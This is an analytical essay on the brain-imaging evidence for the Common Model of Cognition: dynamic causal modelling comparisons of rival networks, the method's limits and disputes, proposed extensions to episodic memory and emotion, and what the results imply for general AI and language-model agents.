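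All of these comparisons also rely on the signal from the basal ganglia, which is probably the worst of the five. In the Parkinson's study, the slow inputs explained a significant amount of activity in most of the grey matter, but not in the basal ganglia. Steffen and Sibert repeated the 2021 comparison in 2025 with 100 people doing the social task, and the Common Model again did best. But it predicted the basal ganglia signal significantly better than a flat line at the average in only 9 of the 100. It is hard to tell a gate from a direct link when the model barely captures the region's activity. The mixed version is the best supported of the three for now, but by less than the *p*-values suggest.

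### Episodic memory, emotion and larger models

The extra connections in the Granger study suggested that episodic memory might play a role, and in 2025 Laird and colleagues proposed separating it from semantic memory, the memory for general facts. They based the proposal on what each kind of memory does. Their paper is about metacognition, an agent's reasoning about its own thinking, and an agent needs a record of its actions to learn from its mistakes. Semantic memory can supply the fact that food belongs in a refrigerator, but not the sequence of steps the agent took to put it there.

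One of their examples is a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in the refrigerator one at a time, opening and closing the door for each. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls its earlier behaviour from episodic memory into working memory, notices that it keeps closing a door it is about to reopen, and learns not to close the door while items remain.

The proposal includes two other changes. Each component would put information about its own state into working memory, such as that a retrieval had failed or a word seemed familiar. Working memory could also hold imagined past or future situations, marked so that the agent did not confuse them with the present. The ordinary cognitive cycle would handle metacognition by operating on the agent's own thinking, without a separate module. Of the three architectures behind the Common Model, only Soar already has separate episodic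 and semantic memories. ACT-R and Sigma each have a single declarative memory that provides some of the same functions, and *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, also from 2025, still gives a single declarative memory as the consensus.

The Granger result agrees with the functional argument but is too uncertain to confirm it. A direct test would be to split the declarative region in two and check whether the larger network fits better. Sibert and colleagues suggested in 2022 that NeuroSynth could supply the two regions. However, the project's tasks are not ideal for this test because none focuses on long-term memory.

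Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, went further and proposed two new modules, one for emotion and one for metacognitive assessment, with connections to all the existing modules and links. Larger models are much harder to test. Five components allow 20 one-way links and about a million possible networks, while seven allow 42 links and more than four trillion networks, so comparing a handful of rivals tests an even smaller share of the possibilities. Steffen and Sibert, in *Leveraging large-scale brain connectivity data to explore and expand the common model*, had planned in 2023 to build expanded versions from meta-analyses and check them against the project's scans. But *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* (2024) warns that dynamic causal modelling will not be able to handle the model as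 it grows. Other methods can, according to the same paper, but researchers would still need a way to compare the alternatives.

Sibert and Stocco presented a simpler test of emotion at a conference in July 2026. According to the abstract (MathPsych, 2026), they treated emotion as a signal that was present or absent depending on the events in each task. In their baseline, emotional content could affect the network only through perception. In the other versions, the signal acted on every component, altered the connections between components, or did both. None of these versions differed significantly from the baseline.

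This is weak evidence against the emotion proposal, because a picture of an angry face may not make viewers feel anything, especially when they only have to match it with another face. Sibert and Stocco similarly concluded that researchers can't simply infer an emotional signal from the events of a task, and will need a better way to measure one before they can say where it enters the network.

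## How much can the comparison show about brains and about building AI?

The 2021 study found that the Common Model's network was the best of the seven it compared. Concluding that the brain is organised that way, or that AI should be, requires several further assumptions, some much safer than others.

### Seven networks out of a million

Dynamic causal modelling only ranks the networks that researchers give it, so it "cannot be used to infer an architecture from the data" (Sibert and colleagues, 2022). Five regions have 20 possible links among them, and each can be present or absent, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible networks. The study compared about one in 150,000 of them.

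That fraction sounds worse than it is, because many of the million are hopeless. In some, for instance, perception has no outgoing links at all. It is more useful to ask how near the rivals came to the Common Model, by counting the links one would have to add or remove to turn one network into the other:

| Rival | Number of links | Links that differ from the Common Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal hub | 8 | 1 |
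| Each of the three hierarchies | 4 | 9 |
| Basal ganglia hub, temporal hub | 8 | 13 |

The researchers tested one of the twenty networks that differ from the Common Model by a single link, and none that differ by two to eight links. A similar network could easily be better, perhaps one with an extra link between perception and long-term memory.

A wider search is feasible. *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* reports fitting all 65,536 networks in one set ten times. Doing the same for a million networks, 200 people and six tasks would take more than a billion fits, but Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, examine a shortcut. The analyst fits only the network that has every link, then calculates the evidence for smaller networks from that one fit. In the simplest case, the analyst compares how plausible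 a strength of zero was for a link before and after seeing the data. If zero has become more plausible, the evidence favors the network without that link.

Researchers have already used a shortcut of this kind on the Human Connectome Project's social task. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (Fales, Song and Lazar, 2026) describes an earlier study that searched a large set of networks joining a motion-sensitive region to one involved in social perception, and selected the fully connected network. Two regions leave little room for any other layout, so this result is very weak evidence against the Common Model. A search using all five regions would naturally start with a fully connected network. The group compared the Common Model with such a network in 2018 but, according to Sibert, left it out in 2021.

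### How strong were the rivals?

The prefrontal hub differs from the Common Model only in lacking the direct link from perception to action, so the Common Model's advantage over it provides no evidence that working memory is central. In the hub network, visual activity can influence motor cortex only through prefrontal cortex. The direct link therefore helps whenever motor activity follows visual activity in a way the prefrontal signal does not capture. Quick button presses might have this effect, as might a route through some region outside the five modeled. Button presses can't be the whole explanation, because the Common Model also outperformed the hub at rest, when nobody was pressing buttons.

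The evidence for a central working memory comes from the comparisons with the other five rivals, but the idea isn't unique to the Common Model. Sibert and colleagues attribute the prefrontal hub to earlier research on how widely the prefrontal cortex connects with the rest of the brain. A neuroscientist who knew that research but not Soar could have predicted nearly the same winning model.

The hierarchies were also a weaker test than they look, because their links run only forward. Razi and Friston (2016), in *The connected brain*, argue that every brain region has reciprocal connections, at least indirectly, and that every computational theory of brain function relies on some form of two-way message passing. Friston led the development of dynamic causal modelling, so this view comes from within the field. Adding return links would give a hierarchy eight links, as many as a hub, and make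 the comparison much fairer.

The task inputs probably put the hierarchical models at a further disadvantage. The extra input for harder trials entered at working memory and could not flow back up the chain, so a hierarchy could not reproduce any stronger response to those trials in the long-term memory region, whatever its link strengths.

In the resting-state study, the inputs acted directly on every region and the hierarchies still did far worse, so the choice of inputs is unlikely to be the only reason they do badly. But a resting scan has no hard and easy trials, so it can't show how much of their poor performance on the tasks came from that choice. The group could find out by repeating the task comparison with the harder condition acting on all five regions.

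### Missing regions and missing replications

A fitted link means that one region's signal helps to explain another's, given the regions in the model. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that five regions leave out large parts of the brain, including the dorsal and ventral attention networks and the cingulo-opercular network. They found it difficult to say what any of these would be in the Common Model, and were unsure, for example, whether the working memory component should include the attention networks. Their visual region also had to stand for all of perception, including hearing.

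If an attention network drives both visual and prefrontal cortex, a model that omits the network may show a link between the two that does not exist. Razi and Friston give the everyday example of a barometer, which falls before rain but does not cause it.

This matters less for a functional theory than for a map of the brain. The Common Model requires that information get from perception to working memory by any route, so an attention network that only relayed signals would not count against it. But if the network selected which signals got through, it would have a separate function, which would be relevant to Kieras's dispute with the model's proposers over whether perception passes through an attentional bottleneck.

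Fales and colleagues also object to choosing voxels around each person's own activation peaks, as the 2021 study did, because differences in the resulting regions can bias the estimated connections. The resting-state study took its regions from a meta-analysis instead, and the same model still ranked first, so this problem probably did not determine the ranking.

The lack of outside replication is more serious. Stocco, Sibert and their collaborators seem to have run all the direct tests of the model's network. Only two of these tests, the four-task study of 2018 and the Parkinson's study, used scans from outside the Human Connectome Project, and neither included the hubs or the hierarchies. The central result therefore depends on one collection of scans, all from healthy young adults.

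*Confronting the connectivity crisis in human M/EEG research* (Jensen, Park and Ferrante, 2025) addresses a similar problem in studies of the brain's electrical and magnetic signals, where findings about connections have rarely been replicated. It proposes that supporters of competing methods agree in advance on a dataset and on what would count as success, ideally with blinded data. The same arrangement would suit the Common Model, because neuroscientists who favour a hierarchical model of the brain could specify their own network instead of having an opponent do it for them.

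### The dispute over dynamic causal modelling

In 2012 Gabriele Lohmann and three colleagues challenged the method itself, arguing that the number of possible networks grows very rapidly, that the procedure for selecting among them may be invalid, and that the resulting models are hard to validate. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook*. Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) welcomed the "vivid debate" in *Response to commentaries on our paper* and called it long overdue.

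The brain-imaging researcher Russ Poldrack (2013) sided with the critics on his blog, calling the reply "pretty much gobbledygook". He thought the theory behind the method was mostly reasonable, but he had doubts about its use on fMRI data, especially by people who press a button in the software without understanding what it does.

The developers' general defence is that each network is a hypothesis about how the data arose, so comparing networks is how science works. This is a good answer if the hypotheses cover the serious possibilities. *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*, an earlier commentary defending the method, said that comparing hundreds of networks was already commonplace, and that in this sense the method could explore as well as confirm. A comparison of seven networks is well short of that. Fales and colleagues now call the method "inherently confirmatory".

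Researchers still use dynamic causal modeling widely. *Task load modulates network interactions between bilateral fronto-parietal and cerebellar areas*, a 2026 study of verbal working memory, applies it to six regions and gives four to six as the usual practical limit. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression* (2025) also describes it as widely used in fMRI, but repeats the warning about how quickly the number of possible networks grows. The method is less accepted in research on electrical and magnetic signals, where Jensen and colleagues say that few treat it as definitive.

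Recent technical criticism has focused on connection strengths. Different sets of strengths can sometimes produce the same predicted signal, and Fales and colleagues point out that little theory explains when researchers can use the data to distinguish between them. They add that the standard fitting procedure tends to underestimate the uncertainty in its results, although slower and more exact procedures have identified the same network as best.

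Simulations support this distinction. In *Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits*, Asadpour, Azimi and Wong-Lin (2026) generated electrical signals from simulated circuits with known connections. The method identified the correct network among the candidates, but its estimates of the connection strengths were often wrong. For real fMRI data, *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* reports that the same network ranked first out of 48 on two separate days, and that in healthy people the choice of network was more robust than the estimated connection strengths. These results give some support to the 2021 ranking, but the simulations included the correct network among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for a real brain.

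The evidence is weaker for the finding that the fitted connection strengths correlate at over 0.8 between tasks, and between tasks and rest. Five of the 14 strengths are self-connections, which are normally negative whatever the person is doing, so there would be some correlation even if the links between regions had nothing in common. Suppose the self-connections were all −0.5 and the other nine strengths varied at random around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The strengths for two unrelated tasks would still correlate at about 0.8. The real figures will differ, but correlating only the nine links between regions would be a better test.

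### What connections leave untested

Even if the network is right, most of the Common Model's assumptions remain open. The equation the researchers fitted represents each region's activity at a given moment as a single number, and nothing in the equation represents a rule, a fact or a goal.

Two machines could have the same five components and nine links. One might store explicit rules and symbols, as Soar does, while the other might consist of five neural networks that exchange long lists of numbers and have no explicit rules. Both would correspond to the same candidate network, so a high score for that network gives no reason to favour one machine over the other.

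The fitted network also has no cognitive cycle. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* lists among the sixteen assumptions that components work in parallel while behaviour is sequential, and that planning arises from a series of cycles rather than from a separate module. The network would score the same if several rules fired at once, as they do in EPIC. Adding a sixth region for planning and seeing whether the fit improved could begin to test the assumption about planning.

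The comparison leaves out learning for a different reason. Razi and Friston explain that the standard method treats connection strengths as fixed during a scan. If a person gets better at a task over those few minutes and the connections change as a result, the method can estimate only one compromise value for each connection. It therefore cannot represent the Common Model's claims about how people store facts or compile rules.

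### From the brain to general AI

In 2022, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird described the brain result for general readers in The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research. They wrote that their model "yields more accurate results than leading models from neuroscience" when researchers use it to describe how brain regions communicate. They also presented it as a guide to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. They argued that it makes sense to draw on the structure of the human mind because humans are the one system proven capable of general intelligence, though they granted that a fundamentally different approach was conceivable.

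It is fair to say that the Common Model beat several simple networks inspired by neuroscience, but "leading models from neuroscience" is too generous a description of them. In the same year as the study, Sibert, Hake and Stocco wrote that these networks were "not exact implementations" of other architectures such as ACT-R or Spaun, a large computer simulation of a brain. One of them, the basal ganglia hub, even goes back to John Anderson, whose ACT-R architecture the Common Model is supposed to summarise.

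The comparison is even weaker evidence about how to build AI than about how brains work. Monkeys also have sensory and motor cortex, a prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and a hippocampus. If the same comparison on monkeys' scans produced the same winner, the layout could not by itself explain why humans can do so much more. The Common Model's community also considers these parts necessary for a human-like mind but does not claim that they are sufficient.

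Some researchers now cite the 2021 result too confidently. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the Common Model as "a brain-inspired framework validated by large-scale neuroscience data". "Validated" is too strong, because the study showed only that the Common Model came first among the seven models compared. "Brain-inspired" is misleading, because the proposers distilled the model mainly from existing architectures and compared it with scans afterwards. In another paper, Ganeriwala et al., a team that includes three of the same four researchers, similarly treat the result as strong evidence that the model's components and pathways match the brain. Neither project depends on that match. The first uses ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between ACT-R and Soar, with people correcting its mistakes,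 and the second converts cognitive models into a form that software can check for errors.

The article's description of AI is out of date. In 2022 it described even systems that wrote fluent text as specialised and limited to narrowly defined tasks. It offered Rosie, an agent built on Soar, as an example of a better approach. Rosie learned 60 puzzles and games from instructions in English, transferred what it learned from one game to another, and could also learn to direct a robot to deliver packages. Developers have built general-purpose language models without needing the Common Model, and by late 2026 a single model can write software, do research-level mathematics, work through long tasks as an agent and, like Rosie, take on new tasks from plain instructions.

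Arguably, developers of language-model agents have been rebuilding the Common Model without meaning to. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) maps the model's components closely onto those of such agents. Declarative memory corresponds to the agent's memory store, perception and action to its tools, and the cycle of rules to the program that controls its steps. Working memory corresponds to the context window, the text the language model can take into account at one time.

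This resemblance is real but not very informative, because almost any agent that acts over time will need some way to take in information, remember it and decide what to do next. The match is also imperfect. The mapping has a separate component for planning, which should not exist under the Common Model, and the language model itself stores skills and facts in the same set of learned numbers instead of in two memories. The resemblance is functional, and brain scans add no support for it.

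The 2022 article makes a better point about learning. It contrasts the small amount of experience Rosie needs with the huge amounts of data used to train other AI systems, and language models still train on far more text than any person could read. If AI developers still have something to learn from the human mind, efficient learning is a good candidate, but the brain comparison did not test it.

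Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took the opposite approach to modeling the human mind with Centaur, published in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, without specifying any cognitive components. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to some new tasks.

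Centaur's predictions are tested against what people actually chose, whereas the 2021 networks predicted only blood-oxygen signals. Accurate predictions still don't make Centaur an explanation of how people think, since it could arrive at the same choices in a very different way. Supporters of the Common Model could build ACT-R or Soar models of the experiments used to test Centaur and measure how close they come to its accuracy.
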